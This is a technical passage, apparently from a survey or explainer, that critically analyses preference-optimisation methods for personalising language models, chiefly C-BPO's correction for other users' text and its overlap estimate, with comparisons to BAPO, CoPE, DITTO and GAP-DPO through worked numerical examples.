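Until the floor takes effect, the correction pushes other people's text down harder than BCO does. It still protects shared features because it increases the push on the target user's own text even more.

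In the row for $\alpha$ = 0.5, the upward push is σ(−z) + σ(z), which is 1 whatever the margin. A constant upward push on a person's own text is next-token training, which OPPU uses for its per-user adapters. At that setting, C-BPO therefore amounts to OPPU's training on the target user's text plus a push against everyone else's.

The loss also doesn't limit the upward pull on shared features. When brevity becomes more likely, the implicit rewards of both journalists' headlines rise and $\delta$ rises with them, so the margins don't change. The pull continues as long as the two kinds of text remain different. This restores the strengthening of task conventions that plain BCO lacks.

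Partly shared preferences are another matter. In the earlier example, 85% of the punster's headlines are short, against 95% of everyone else's. A classifier trained all the way to the optimum of the C-BPO loss would give each kind of headline the margin

$$r_\theta - \delta = \log \frac{(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{auxiliary}} - \alpha\,p_{\text{target}}}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.2, this is −0.14 for a short headline and 1.79 for a long one. The gap is 1.93, compared with 1.21 under plain BCO, so the correction makes the caricature worse. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of a long headline would go up by a factor of about 240 million instead of 180,000.

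This happens because subtracting the punster's share from everyone else's headlines removes proportionally more of the long ones. The "purified" negatives then contain even fewer long headlines than before, which increases the contrast with the punster. The correction helps preserve a preference that two users share to exactly the same degree. But if the target user holds the preference a little less often than other people, long enough training with the correction will remove it faster than training without the correction. Real training stops far short of the optimum, so it's hard to know how much of this exaggeration reaches the finished model.

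### When the floor switches the contrast off

The corrected negative term reaches zero when $\ell_-$ on the auxiliary texts equals $\alpha$ times $\ell_-$ on the target texts. With margins of $\pm m$, this happens at

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-m}\big) = \frac{\alpha\,m}{1-\alpha}$$

The solution is about 0.48 for $\alpha$ = 0.5 and about 1.1 for $\alpha$ = 0.2. Past that point the floor removes the negative term, and training only raises the probability of the target user's own text, with strength $\sigma(-m)$. A later batch can restore the term if its texts are less well separated.

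These margins are small. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a margin of 0.48 corresponds to a change of 4.8 in the log-probability of a whole text. That is a shift of about 1% in the probability of each token in a 500-token review, or about 27% in a 20-token headline. The contrast with other users could therefore end quite early in training on long texts and last much longer on short ones. Ma and colleagues don't report how often the floor was active, so it's unclear how much of C-BPO's training used other people's text at all.

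The floor also provides a check on the theory. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the auxiliary texts were like the target user's, any increase in her margin would also show up in that fraction. Their $\ell_-$ would rise too, and the estimate could not become negative on fresh text, except through sampling noise. A clearly negative estimate on fresh text would therefore mean that the assumed mixture is wrong, though on training text it might just mean that the model has memorised the examples.

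### Mixed collections and mixed texts

The identity needs a collection in which some whole examples are positive and the rest are negative. The 100 anonymous reviews fit this description. The auxiliary set in C-BPO doesn't, because it consists entirely of texts that other people wrote. What it has in common with the target user is spread through every text: a review by someone else may have her brevity, a stranger's jokes and a layout that everybody uses. (Scholarly papers could be a partial exception, since a co-author's history may include a paper that is also the target user's.)

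In *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) used nearly the same correction where the assumption does hold. They trained a network to give similar images similar internal representations and dissimilar images different ones. The dissimilar images, called negatives, are usually drawn at random, so a picture of a dog is sometimes contrasted with another dog. With ten equally common classes, one in ten negatives is false, and each of those is entirely false. The researchers subtracted the expected contribution of the false negatives and set a minimum value for the result. This raised classification accuracy by 4.26% on the STL10 image dataset.

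They also checked the correction by training another network using only true negatives, which was possible because one of their datasets, CIFAR-10, has a class label for every image. The corrected network's representations were closer to this network's than the uncorrected network's were. C-BPO can't be checked this way, because nobody has marked which parts of a stranger's review the target user would have written.

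Ma and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and defend the correction in an appendix. They suppose that a text's representation splits into two independent parts, a general part that users share and a specific part that reflects habits unique to the writer. Training against the auxiliary texts, which come from other users, therefore suppresses the general part, and the subtracted term, $-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell_-]$, strengthens it again. On this view, $\alpha$ measures how much of the auxiliary material is shared, rather than counting texts.

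This is a reasonable account of why the correction might help, and the upward pull calculated above agrees with its direction. But it doesn't establish the identity for features. The identity holds for a collection of texts because the average loss over the collection is the weighted average of the losses over its parts. The loss on a single text isn't a weighted average of a loss on its shared features and a loss on its distinctive ones, because $\ell_-$ is a curved function of one number that depends on the whole text. So C-BPO's estimate of the negative loss isn't guaranteed to be unbiased.

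Ma and colleagues also say that the subtracted term "precisely offsets" the mistaken push against shared features. With margins of $\pm m$ and equally common features, an exact offset would require $\alpha\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m)$, which gives an $m$ of 0.69 for $\alpha$ = 0.5 and 1.61 for $\alpha$ = 0.2. The floor removes the subtracted term before $m gets that large. Until then, the term offsets only part of the push, and BCO's ordinary positive term offsets the rest.

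The assumption about random selection needs a similar reinterpretation. Ma and colleagues suggest treating the target user's texts as random draws from the good features available in everyone's writing, but people don't choose their features at random, and the overlap varies from text to text. A single $\alpha$ applies the same correction to another customer's kettle review, which probably contains much that the woman would write about her own kettle, and to a review of a horror novel, which contains much less.

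This kind of uneven overlap is a recognised problem for positive-unlabelled methods. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models trained on whether users copied a chatbot's answer. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good conversational one, so an uncopied conversational answer is much more likely to be good than an uncopied factual one. Wang and colleagues argue that standard positive-unlabelled methods don't apply here, because those methods typically assume that every unlabelled example is equally likely to be good.

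Wang and colleagues solve this by estimating how likely the user was to be satisfied with each answer and how likely she was to act on it. From these estimates, they calculate the probability that each uncopied answer is a hidden positive. They prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. Applying a similar approach to C-BPO would give each auxiliary text its own $\alpha$, so the kettle review would get a larger correction than the horror novel. But it would still treat each text as a single unit, so it couldn't separate the brevity in a stranger's review from the jokes.

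### Results on five tasks

The weakness of the theory doesn't mean that the method fails. Ma and colleagues tested C-BPO on the same five writing tasks as the other methods, again with Mistral-7B and equal numbers of target and auxiliary texts. They also compared it with CoPE, a DPO-based method in which the rejected responses are written by the model itself. Each cell gives ROUGE-1 and then ROUGE-L:

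| Task | CoPE | C-BPO | C-BPO's lead over OPPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstract | 0.392 / 0.239 | 0.398 / 0.269 | 0.020 / 0.051 |
| Product review | 0.335 / 0.146 | 0.353 / 0.154 | 0.034 / 0.020 |
| Reddit post | 0.281 / 0.120 | 0.291 / 0.118 | 0.013 / 0.006 |
| News headline | 0.205 / 0.184 | 0.215 / 0.198 | 0.012 / 0.016 |
| Paper title | 0.519 / 0.461 | 0.539 / 0.481 | 0.029 / 0.027 |

C-BPO has the best score in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is ROUGE-L on Reddit posts, where Ma and colleagues report 0.118 for C-BPO and 0.120 for CoPE. Some of the gaps in C-BPO's favour are also tiny, such as 0.006 on abstracts, and the table has no error ranges. Ma and colleagues also report that C-BPO had the highest average ROUGE-L over the five tasks with two other base models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

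The comparison with plain BCO is the most informative, because both methods used the same learning rate, number of passes and kind of negatives. C-BPO's ROUGE-1 is higher by 0.018 to 0.038 across the tasks. On headlines and titles, where BCO scored below the task adapter it started from, C-BPO scored above that adapter by 0.015 and 0.025 respectively. Shared format seems to matter most in these two tasks, so a method that protects shared features ought to help there.

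But extra weight on the target user's own text could produce the same pattern without any theory of mixtures. The subtracted term works by adding this weight, and past the floor only the target user's text remains. A fair control would be a version of BCO that just weights the target user's texts more heavily, as KTO's $\lambda_D$ allows. If it matched C-BPO, the idea of purified negatives would be unnecessary. Ma and colleagues don't report this control.

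C-BPO's lead over OPPU is harder to attribute, because the two differ in learning rate and number of passes (three for C-BPO, two for OPPU). The lead is good evidence that C-BPO's whole recipe works on these benchmarks, but not that the lead comes from other users' text.

### The log-probability test

Ma and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that the correction preserves what users share. Plain BCO had lowered the log-probabilities of the other users' text in a test on similar users, and they repeated that test with C-BPO.

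The plotted changes per token range from about −0.25 to 0. A change of −0.25 makes a token 22% less likely, and a change of −0.05 makes it 5% less likely. C-BPO's changes stayed closer to zero than BCO's. Ma and colleagues conclude that the correction protects common knowledge and alters only what is individual.

The smaller fall is expected from the gradients, because C-BPO adds an upward pull on shared features and its floor can stop the push against other users altogether. But the test doesn't separate shared tokens from distinctive ones, so C-BPO may also have suppressed the habits that set similar users apart less. If so, it weakened the contrast in general instead of directing it at individual habits.

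Sorting the tokens by who uses them would settle this. If C-BPO works as intended, wording that everyone in the group uses should keep its probability, while phrases that only one of the other users favours should lose about as much probability as under BCO. The test also personalised the model to only one randomly chosen user, a small sample for a claim about users in general.

### Anchoring to the model's own answers

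Shared knowledge can also be protected without estimating the overlap between users. In *BAPO*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that training a chat model with DPO towards one style or subject area lowered the probability of both the rejected responses and the answers the model would have given before training. They call these earlier answers *base responses*, and suspected that losing them also meant losing general knowledge.

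DPO's own restraint doesn't prevent this. It compares the trained model with the reference model only on the preferred and rejected responses, so it puts no direct limit on what happens to any other text. BAPO adds a penalty for the base response $y_b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BAPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\right)$$

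The penalty is zero unless the base response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Lee and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5 in their main experiments. Generating the base responses once and storing them avoids most of the extra computation during training.

They tested BAPO on Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. One set of experiments trained a separate model for each of six styles, such as concise, friendly or suitable for a primary-school pupil. The averages, in per cent, were:

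| Test | Before training | DPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 79.8 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| Social reasoning | 72.0 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| Honesty | 80.3 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| Harmlessness | 89.7 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Ranks the preferred response higher | – | 93.2 | 97.8 |

BAPO preserved most of what DPO lost, except on harmlessness, and learned the preferences better. Its honesty scores varied much less across styles, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points against 4.8 for DPO. The benefit was far smaller with a second model, Gemma-2B. BAPO scored 51.5 on the science questions and DPO 51.3, and both scored 95.4 on ranking the preferred response higher.

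BAPO's anchor preserves what the base model had already learned, whether or not any user shares it, while C-BPO is supposed to preserve what users have in common, including tastes that the base model might lack. BAPO needs no overlap coefficient or assumption about mixtures, but it can preserve behaviours the target user wants to remove. Lee and colleagues warn that a personalised model may inherit its base model's biases in this way.

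The woman with the kettle could run into this problem. Suppose the gushing draft from the earlier example is what the model would have written for her before training. Its log-probability fell from −110 to −120, as she wanted. With $\lambda$ at 5, BAPO would add a penalty of 5 × 10 = 50 for that drop, while the DPO loss on her pair of drafts was only 0.05. Training would then mostly push the gushing draft's probability back up. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the rejected responses came from other styles rather than from the model's own first answer, so the anchor and the preference were less likely to conflict.

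Starting from the task adapter would reduce the conflict, because its drafts already follow the task's conventions. The anchor doesn't depend on DPO's pairs, so a trainer could add it to BCO to penalise any fall in the probability of the task adapter's own review or headline. Ma and colleagues didn't use BAPO as a baseline, and they measured ROUGE but not general knowledge. Lee and colleagues did measure general knowledge, but they trained on broad styles and subject areas rather than individual people's histories.

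## Choosing the other users, how much of their data, and how strong a correction

Training a model with C-BPO requires deciding whose texts to use as the auxiliary set, how many to take, and how large to make the overlap coefficient $\alpha$. Ma and colleagues varied each choice from the defaults of their main experiments, which were random texts, equal numbers and an estimated $\alpha$. They published these results as plots without exact scores, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

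### Near, far and random users

To compare different kinds of auxiliary users, Ma and colleagues built three sets of other people's texts, each as large as the target user's history. One set contained the texts nearest to that history, one contained the farthest, and one was a random selection. They measured distance with BGE-M3, an embedding model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists indicates how different the texts are.

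The uncorrected methods, KTO and BCO, did clearly worse with the near texts than with random ones. The far texts helped them little, and both methods still scored below OPPU. C-BPO did well with all three sets and improved most with the far set.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to preference overlap. Near users share most of the target user's preferences, so treating their texts as negatives suppresses more of those preferences, while far users provide the clearest contrast. On this view, the best auxiliary reviewers for the woman with the kettle are those least like her.

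The floor in C-BPO's loss is another possible explanation. Far texts are easy to tell apart from hers, so the margins should grow quickly and the floor should soon remove the negative term. C-BPO's best results may therefore come from runs that stopped using other people's text early. But far users also need a lower $\alpha$, which delays the floor. Recording how often the floor was active in each group would show which effect was larger.

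### Distance in topic or in style

These results are also hard to interpret because BGE-M3 probably measures topic much better than style. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *M3-Embedding*, trained it to find passages relevant to a query. They used 1.2 billion pairs of texts, such as a title and its article, and later questions paired with passages that answer them. Training moved the embeddings of paired texts closer together and those of unrelated texts apart. A title and its article share a subject but rarely a style, so this training rewards the model for ignoring style.

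Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, tested 40 models on datasets about style. One of their tests asks whether two passages have the same author. A perfect score is 100, and guessing gets about 50. They didn't test BGE-M3, but they did test a model from the same family, BGE-large. They also tested CISR, whose developers trained it on pairs of texts by one author about different topics:

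| Model | Topic gives the author away | Topic helps somewhat | Topic gives no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 87.1 | 66.8 | 44.2 |
| CISR | 79.4 | 70.7 | 65.6 |

When topic could not help, BGE-large did slightly worse than guessing. *StyleDistance* (2024) reports a similar result from another test, in which only models trained to be independent of content captured style better than content.

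The near users in the experiment therefore probably wrote about the same subjects as the target user. For the woman with the kettle, they would be other reviewers of kettles and toasters, whatever their style. The far users might review horror novels, but some of them might open with the complaint and avoid exclamation marks, as she does.

This weakens the case that KTO and BCO did badly with near users because of shared tastes. Other people's kettle reviews are full of words like "boil", "lid" and "spout", which she needs for her own draft. Training against those reviews makes these words less likely, which could lower her ROUGE score even if the model still matched her style. Shared subject vocabulary is also a kind of overlap, but it differs from a shared taste for short sentences.

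*Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) points out that content can be a legitimate way to tell authors apart, and that separating it completely from style may be impossible. But a drafting tool has little use for what topic reveals about a person, because the woman tells the model which product to review.

A more useful auxiliary reviewer would write about similar topics in a very different style from hers. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) compares a user's review with other people's reviews of the same item. The method turns the differences into embeddings and feeds them to the model, but a trainer could also choose negatives from other people's reviews of the same item. A gushing review of the kettle she reviewed would show what she leaves out much better than a review of a horror novel.

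This requires several people to have written about the same thing, which is common for products and rare for scholarly papers. Where they haven't, a trainer could use an ordinary embedding model to find texts on similar topics, then a style model to pick the ones least similar in style. Testing all four combinations of near and far topic with near and far style would show whether C-BPO's gain from far users is related to style.

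Users similar to the target user may also be more valuable in another role. *Personalized Digital Health Modeling with Adaptive Support Users* (2026), which concerns health data rather than writing, keeps both very similar and very dissimilar people in the training pool. The similar people are meant to supply signals that agree with the target user's, and the dissimilar people are meant to supply a contrast. C-BPO gives every auxiliary text the same role, even one that the target user could almost have written.

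### How many auxiliary texts to use

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of data quantity on the 40 test users with the longest histories. They trained on varying percentages of each history, with 0.5, 1 or 1.5 auxiliary texts for every target text.

When they used less than half of the target user's history, a ratio of 1.5 gave worse results than a ratio of 1. The higher ratio did better only once the model had enough of the target user's own text. They suggest the model needs a strong enough "positive" anchor before it can learn much from other people.

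The total amount of other people's text doesn't seem to be what causes the harm. Consider a user with 400 past texts. With a quarter of her history, a ratio of 1.5 means 100 of her own texts and 150 by others, and by these results she would be better off with only 100 by others. With her full history, a ratio of 1 means 400 texts by others, and by the same results she would probably gain from more.

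It's not obvious why the ratio should matter this much. The published loss averages over each set separately, so adding texts from other people should make their average more representative without giving it more weight. If the training code averages over all the texts in a batch, a ratio of 1.5 gives other people's texts 60% of the weight. The experiment would then partly test the weighting, which a trainer could adjust without collecting more data.

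Without the separate moving averages for the reference point $\delta$, C-BPO's results got worse as the ratio moved away from 1. At a ratio of 1.5 with little target history, it fell below OPPU, so the user would have been better off without the other people's texts. Removing the moving averages did less harm when the target history was longer.

In the earlier example with implicit rewards of 1 and −1, a joint average would set $\delta$ to −0.2 instead of 0 when the ratio is 1.5. Under plain BCO, the upward push on a target text would then fall from 0.27 to 0.23 and the downward push on an auxiliary text would rise from 0.27 to 0.31, so training would concentrate on suppressing other people's text.

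We can learn little from these results about people with short histories, because Ma and colleagues give the turning point as a percentage of a long history, not as a number of texts. Half of the average history in the paper-title task is 222 texts, over seven times as many as the woman with the kettle has written. The trend suggests taking no more than one auxiliary review for each of her 30 reviews, but that is an extrapolation.

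### Estimating the overlap coefficient

Ma and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ before training in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on text embeddings to tell the target user's texts from the auxiliary texts. Its score $g(x)$ is the probability that text $x$ belongs to the target user.
2. Average the scores of some target texts that the classifier didn't see in training. Call this average $c$.
3. Average the scores of the auxiliary texts and divide by $c$. The result is $\alpha$.

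Suppose the woman's held-out reviews score 0.8 on average and the other people's reviews score 0.2. Then $\alpha$ is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the classifier couldn't tell her reviews from theirs, both averages would be the same and $\alpha$ would be 1.

The procedure adapts a method from *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008). The method assumes a single collection in which a random fraction $c$ of the positive examples have labels. A classifier that predicts whether an example has a label will give a definite positive a score of $c$, because that is how often positives have labels. The average score of held-out labelled examples therefore estimates $c$. In an artificial dataset where the true value was 0.2, the estimate from only 20 held-out examples was 0.193.

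Elkan and Noto then computed a separate weight for each unlabelled example, equal to the probability that it is a hidden positive:

$$w(x) = \frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}$$

They put every unlabelled example into the training data twice, once as a positive with weight $w$ and once as a negative with weight $1-w$. The average of $w$ over the unlabelled examples estimates $\alpha$, the share of them that are positive.

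The two calculations agree when the scores are clear-cut. Suppose a quarter of the auxiliary reviews score 0.8 and the rest score 0. The average score is 0.2, so the formula from Ma and colleagues gives 0.25. The weights are 1 for that quarter and 0 for the rest, so their average is also 0.25.

If every auxiliary review instead scores exactly 0.2, the simpler formula still gives 0.25, but each weight is (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.0625, a quarter as much. This case is closer to real writing, where most strangers' reviews are slightly like hers and none are by her. C-BPO's estimate of $\alpha$ is probably too high here by the standard of the original method.

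The weights also correct for each text separately, which C-BPO does not do. With $c$ at 0.8, a stranger's kettle review that scores 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, while a review of a horror novel that scores 0.1 gets 0.03.

### How topic distorts the estimate

A classifier can also separate two people's texts for reasons unrelated to their preferences. Suppose the woman reviews only kitchenware and the random auxiliary reviews are mostly about novels and tents. If the embeddings record topic, her held-out reviews might score 0.98 and the auxiliary reviews 0.01, which puts $\alpha$ at about 0.01. C-BPO would then be almost identical to plain BCO.

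Yet people reviewing kettles, novels and tents all usually name the product, give a verdict and support it with reasons. The correction is supposed to protect these shared conventions, but here it would almost disappear because the reviewers bought different things. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* describes the same risk for authorship in general, where topic alone may be enough to identify an author who discusses only a narrow range of subjects.

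Overfitting can lower the estimate too. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* that Elkan and Noto's approach fails badly with classifiers that can overfit. With 30 reviews in each set and hundreds of numbers per embedding, even a simple classifier can usually separate the two sets perfectly. Ma and colleagues hold out some of the target user's texts but none of the auxiliary ones, so they average the auxiliary scores over texts that the classifier may have memorised. If memorisation lowers that average from 0.2 to 0.05 while $c$ stays at 0.8, the estimate of $\alpha$ drops from 0.25 to 0.06.

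The experiments give the estimate some support. When Ma and colleagues tried a range of values, near users needed a higher $\alpha$ and far users did best with a lower one, as the theory predicts. For random users, the estimated value was close to the best. Ma and colleagues didn't show the estimate for the near and far groups, which would have been a harder test. They also list C-BPO's sensitivity to $\alpha$ among its limitations.

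A trainer could skip the estimate and try several values of $\alpha$ on held-out text. This works for someone with hundreds of past texts. The woman with the kettle might be able to hold out only six reviews, and the value that does best on those six could easily do so by luck.

### When the share of positives can be known

Even a perfect classifier and unlimited data can't determine $\alpha$ without further assumptions. In the earlier example, a shop has 100 anonymous reviews, 20 of them by the woman. Someone who didn't know that number couldn't tell from the texts whether she wrote all 20, or wrote only ten and other people wrote ten that read just like hers.

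Garg and colleagues give the general argument. Let the unlabelled texts follow the distribution $P_u = \alpha P_p + (1-\alpha)P_n$, where $P_p$ describes the positives and $P_n$ the negatives. For any $\gamma$ between 0 and $\alpha$, it is possible to move a share $\gamma$ of the positives into the negatives:

$$P_u = (\alpha-\gamma)\,P_p + (1-\alpha+\gamma)\,P_n', \qquad P_n' = \frac{\gamma P_p + (1-\alpha)P_n}{1-\alpha+\gamma}$$

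A smaller share of positives fits the data equally well. As *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) explains, the data can reveal only the largest possible share. That maximum is the true share if the negatives are *irreducible*, meaning they aren't a mixture containing the positive distribution.

Bekker and Davis list four assumptions that make the share identifiable. The strongest is that positives and negatives never overlap, and the weakest is irreducibility. The two in between both assume that some identifiable region contains only positives.

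Elkan and Noto's average needs the strongest assumption, because a positive example scores exactly $c$ only if no negative example could look the same. Elkan and Noto also say that the share can't be identified when the labelled and unlabelled sets are separate samples, as in C-BPO. For separate samples, Bekker and Davis multiply $(1-c)/c$ by the number of labelled examples per unlabelled one. With $c$ at 0.8 and sets of equal size, this again gives 0.25. But the conversion takes $c$ as known, so it still needs an assumption.

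Garg and colleagues propose a way to estimate the share of positives among unlabelled examples. For a given score threshold, they divide the fraction of unlabelled examples that score above it by the fraction of labelled positives that do. They choose the threshold that makes this ratio smallest, with an allowance for sampling error. The method requires only that the highest scores belong to positives alone, in which case the ratio converges to the true share as the data grow.

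The two journalists show how much the choice of estimator can matter. The punster's headlines are short 85% of the time, and everyone else's are short 95% of the time. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier, trained on equal numbers of both, uses only headline length. It gives a short headline a 0.47 probability of being his and a long one 0.75. The average probability is 0.51 for his headlines and 0.49 for the others, so the formula from Ma and colleagues gives an $\alpha$ of 0.95.

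That value cannot be the share of positives. Long headlines make up 15% of his headlines and only 5% of everyone else's, so at most a third of the other headlines could follow his distribution. The estimator from Garg and colleagues would give this one-third figure using the long headlines alone. With $\alpha$ at 0.95, C-BPO's floor would remove the negative term almost as soon as training began to separate the two sets.

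The estimated $\alpha$ for the same two writers could therefore be near 1 with a classifier that uses only length and near 0 with one that uses topic. The better estimator doesn't fix the near-zero estimate, because it also gives 0 if no stranger's text scores as high as the target user's. A trainer would need a representation that encodes the relevant preferences, and BGE-M3 probably doesn't provide one.

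The damage from a wrong value depends on its direction. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) works this out for a correction of the same form. Applied to C-BPO's negative loss before the floor, with $\tilde\alpha$ as the value used and $\alpha$ as the true one, the error is

$$\frac{\alpha-\tilde\alpha}{1-\tilde\alpha}\,\big(R^-_{\text{positive}} - R^-_{\text{negative}}\big)$$

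If the true share is 0.25, an estimate of 0.05 makes the first factor 0.21, while an estimate of 0.45 makes it −0.36. An overestimate therefore distorts the loss more than an equally large underestimate, although the floor limits the effect. The error is zero at the start of training, when both losses are equal, and grows as the model separates the two kinds of text. This assumes that a true share exists, which is doubtful for mixed texts.

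### Privacy of the auxiliary users

C-BPO needs other people's raw histories in one place. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this creates privacy risks and rules out settings where the text has to stay on users' devices, as in federated training. OPPU's task adapter also needs other people's texts, but the provider can delete them once the adapter is finished. With C-BPO, the provider has to keep a pool of other people's histories for as long as it wants to train models for new customers.

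Each person's writing also affects many other people's adapters. Suppose every customer of the shop has 30 reviews, and the shop draws 30 negatives at random for each customer. Each review then serves as a negative for one other customer on average, so the woman's 30 reviews would help to train the adapters of about 30 strangers. If she later asked the shop to delete her data, it would have to retrain all of those adapters to remove her influence completely. Having her reviews used so widely may not trouble her much, since she posted them publicly, but it would be a serious problem with emails or private chats.

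Methods for private preference training may not cover this. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) protects only the choice between two responses. Its method guarantees that swapping the preferred and rejected responses changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$, or about 2.7 when $\epsilon$ is 1. The guarantee weakens with repeated use, and three passes at that setting allow a factor of about 20.

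PrivDPO needs little noise because swapping the two responses in a preference pair changes the training gradient along only one direction, which depends on the text alone. The method randomly rescales the loss so that the randomness affects only that direction. It has been used to train models with up to 32 billion parameters.

But Jiang and colleagues assume that an attacker already knows the prompt and both responses. This is reasonable for much DPO data, where the prompts are often public and a model wrote the responses. In C-BPO, the auxiliary users might want to keep the text itself private. A version of PrivDPO for binary feedback might hide whether a text served as a good or a bad example, but it would not hide its content.

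Standard differential privacy covers the whole record, including its text. The usual method limits how much each example can change the model and adds noise to the training updates, which tends to make the model less accurate. The basic guarantee protects one record at a time, so it is much weaker for a person's 30 reviews taken together. It also limits only what someone can learn from the trained adapter, and the provider would still hold the original texts.

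## Other users' text compared with machine-written text as the rejected example

The main alternative to using other people's reviews as negatives is to have the model write the negatives. Suppose the woman with the kettle once reviewed a saucepan. The trainer gives the model the saucepan's product details and asks for a review, then treats her real review as the preferred response and the model's as the rejected one. Both reviews are about the same saucepan, and the pair suits DPO because they respond to the same prompt.

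### Turning a few examples into many pairs

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, developed DITTO for people who supply fewer than ten examples of their writing. DITTO briefly fine-tunes the model on the examples, samples drafts for the same prompts, and runs DPO with the person's own text as the preferred example and the drafts as the rejected ones. It samples new drafts as training continues. The researchers assume that the person's text is, on average, at least as good as the model's by her own standards, so they can pair one example with any number of drafts.

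Training a model to make every draft less likely and only a handful of examples more likely can cause overfitting, so DITTO varies the pairs. In each batch, 70% of pairs rank the person's text above a new draft, 20% rank it above a draft from an earlier version of the model, and 10% rank a later draft above an earlier one.

With Mistral 7B and texts by known authors, DITTO had a win rate 11 percentage points higher on average than fine-tuning on the examples alone. In a study of 16 people writing emails, the advantage was 12 points. These results are more relevant to someone with 30 reviews than most results on LaMP. But DITTO was compared only with fine-tuning, prompting and other ways of training a model against its own output, so the results don't show whether other people's text would have worked better as the rejected example.

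### How CoPE picks the draft to reject

CoPE, the DPO-based method that Ma and colleagues used as a baseline, comes from Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*. They avoid other users' text as negatives for practical and privacy reasons. (The drafts still come from a task adapter trained on other people's writing, so CoPE does involve pooling.)

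CoPE starts with a per-user adapter trained as in OPPU. For each past prompt, the task-adapted model writes three drafts. The trainer computes each draft's implicit reward, which is the log of the ratio of its probability under the user's model to its probability under the task-adapted model. If the three rewards are −4, −1 and 2, the first draft becomes the rejected response, because per-user training has made it much less likely. This should reduce false negatives, since a draft that sounds like the user will usually have a higher reward.

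The lowest-reward draft is the one most likely to make an easy pair, which has little effect on training. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two log-ratios. Bu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 3.0 for headlines and titles, so a pair with a gap of 2 gets a weight of 0.002, compared with 0.5 for a tied pair.

CoPE also uses a method called contrastive decoding to generate text after training. At each step, it considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. It scores each token by taking its log-probability under the user's model and subtracting a fraction of its log-probability under the task-adapted model. Suppose the user's model gives "good" a probability of 0.25 and "sturdy" 0.20, while the task-adapted model gives them 0.40 and 0.10. With a fraction of 0.3, "good" scores −1.11 and "sturdy" scores −0.92, so the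 model writes "sturdy". This method requires running both models for every token.

About half of CoPE's gain on abstracts comes from this decoding step. DPO alone raised ROUGE-1 from OPPU's 0.378 to 0.386, decoding alone raised it to 0.385, and the two together reached 0.392. On headlines, all four versions scored between 0.203 and 0.205.

### Choosing both responses from a pool of drafts

A trainer can also take both the preferred and the rejected response from the model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of this kind, called DICE, for general chat models. DICE samples several responses from a model already trained with DPO, labels the one with the highest implicit reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, and runs DPO again.

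Without a correction, the preferred responses were 1,031 characters longer on average than the rejected ones, so DICE subtracts a penalty for length. It also mixes in some of the original human preference data. For personalisation, DICE's weakness is that its rewards contain only what the model has already learned. It can strengthen habits the model picked up in earlier training, but any that training missed don't affect which pairs it chooses.

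GAP-DPO brings the user's real text back in as a standard of comparison. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, sample ten drafts for each prompt and measure the quality $q$ of each draft by its ROUGE score against what the user actually wrote. They then choose the preferred draft $a$ and the rejected draft $b$ that maximise

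$$\sigma(-\hat z_{ab})\,(q_a - q_b)$$

Here $\hat z_{ab}$ is the implicit reward of $a$ minus that of $b$, according to an earlier or auxiliary model. The factor $\sigma(-\hat z_{ab})$ is close to 1 when that model wrongly ranks $b$ well above $a$, and close to 0 when it already ranks $a$ well above $b$.

The rule estimates how much one DPO step on a pair would raise the expected quality of the model's output. The step moves the weights in the direction $\beta\,\sigma(-z)(g_a - g_b)$, where $g$ is the gradient of a draft's log-probability. The gradient of expected quality, estimated from the same two drafts, is proportional to $q_a g_a + q_b g_b$. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ have equal length and are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of the two directions reduces to the rule above.

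Two drafts of one review share many words, so their gradients may not be perpendicular. If the gradients have equal lengths and the cosine of the angle between them is $\rho$, the estimated gain is multiplied by $1-\rho$. The rule therefore overestimates the gain from pairs of very similar drafts.

Suppose the pool for the saucepan contains just four drafts:

| Draft | ROUGE-1 against her review | Implicit reward |
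|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.38 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.25 | −1.0 |

Four of the six possible pairs score more than 0.01:

| Preferred / rejected | Quality gap | $\hat z$ | Gate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A / D | 0.17 | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.020 |
| B / D | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.049 |
| B / C | 0.08 | −2.0 | 0.88 | 0.070 |
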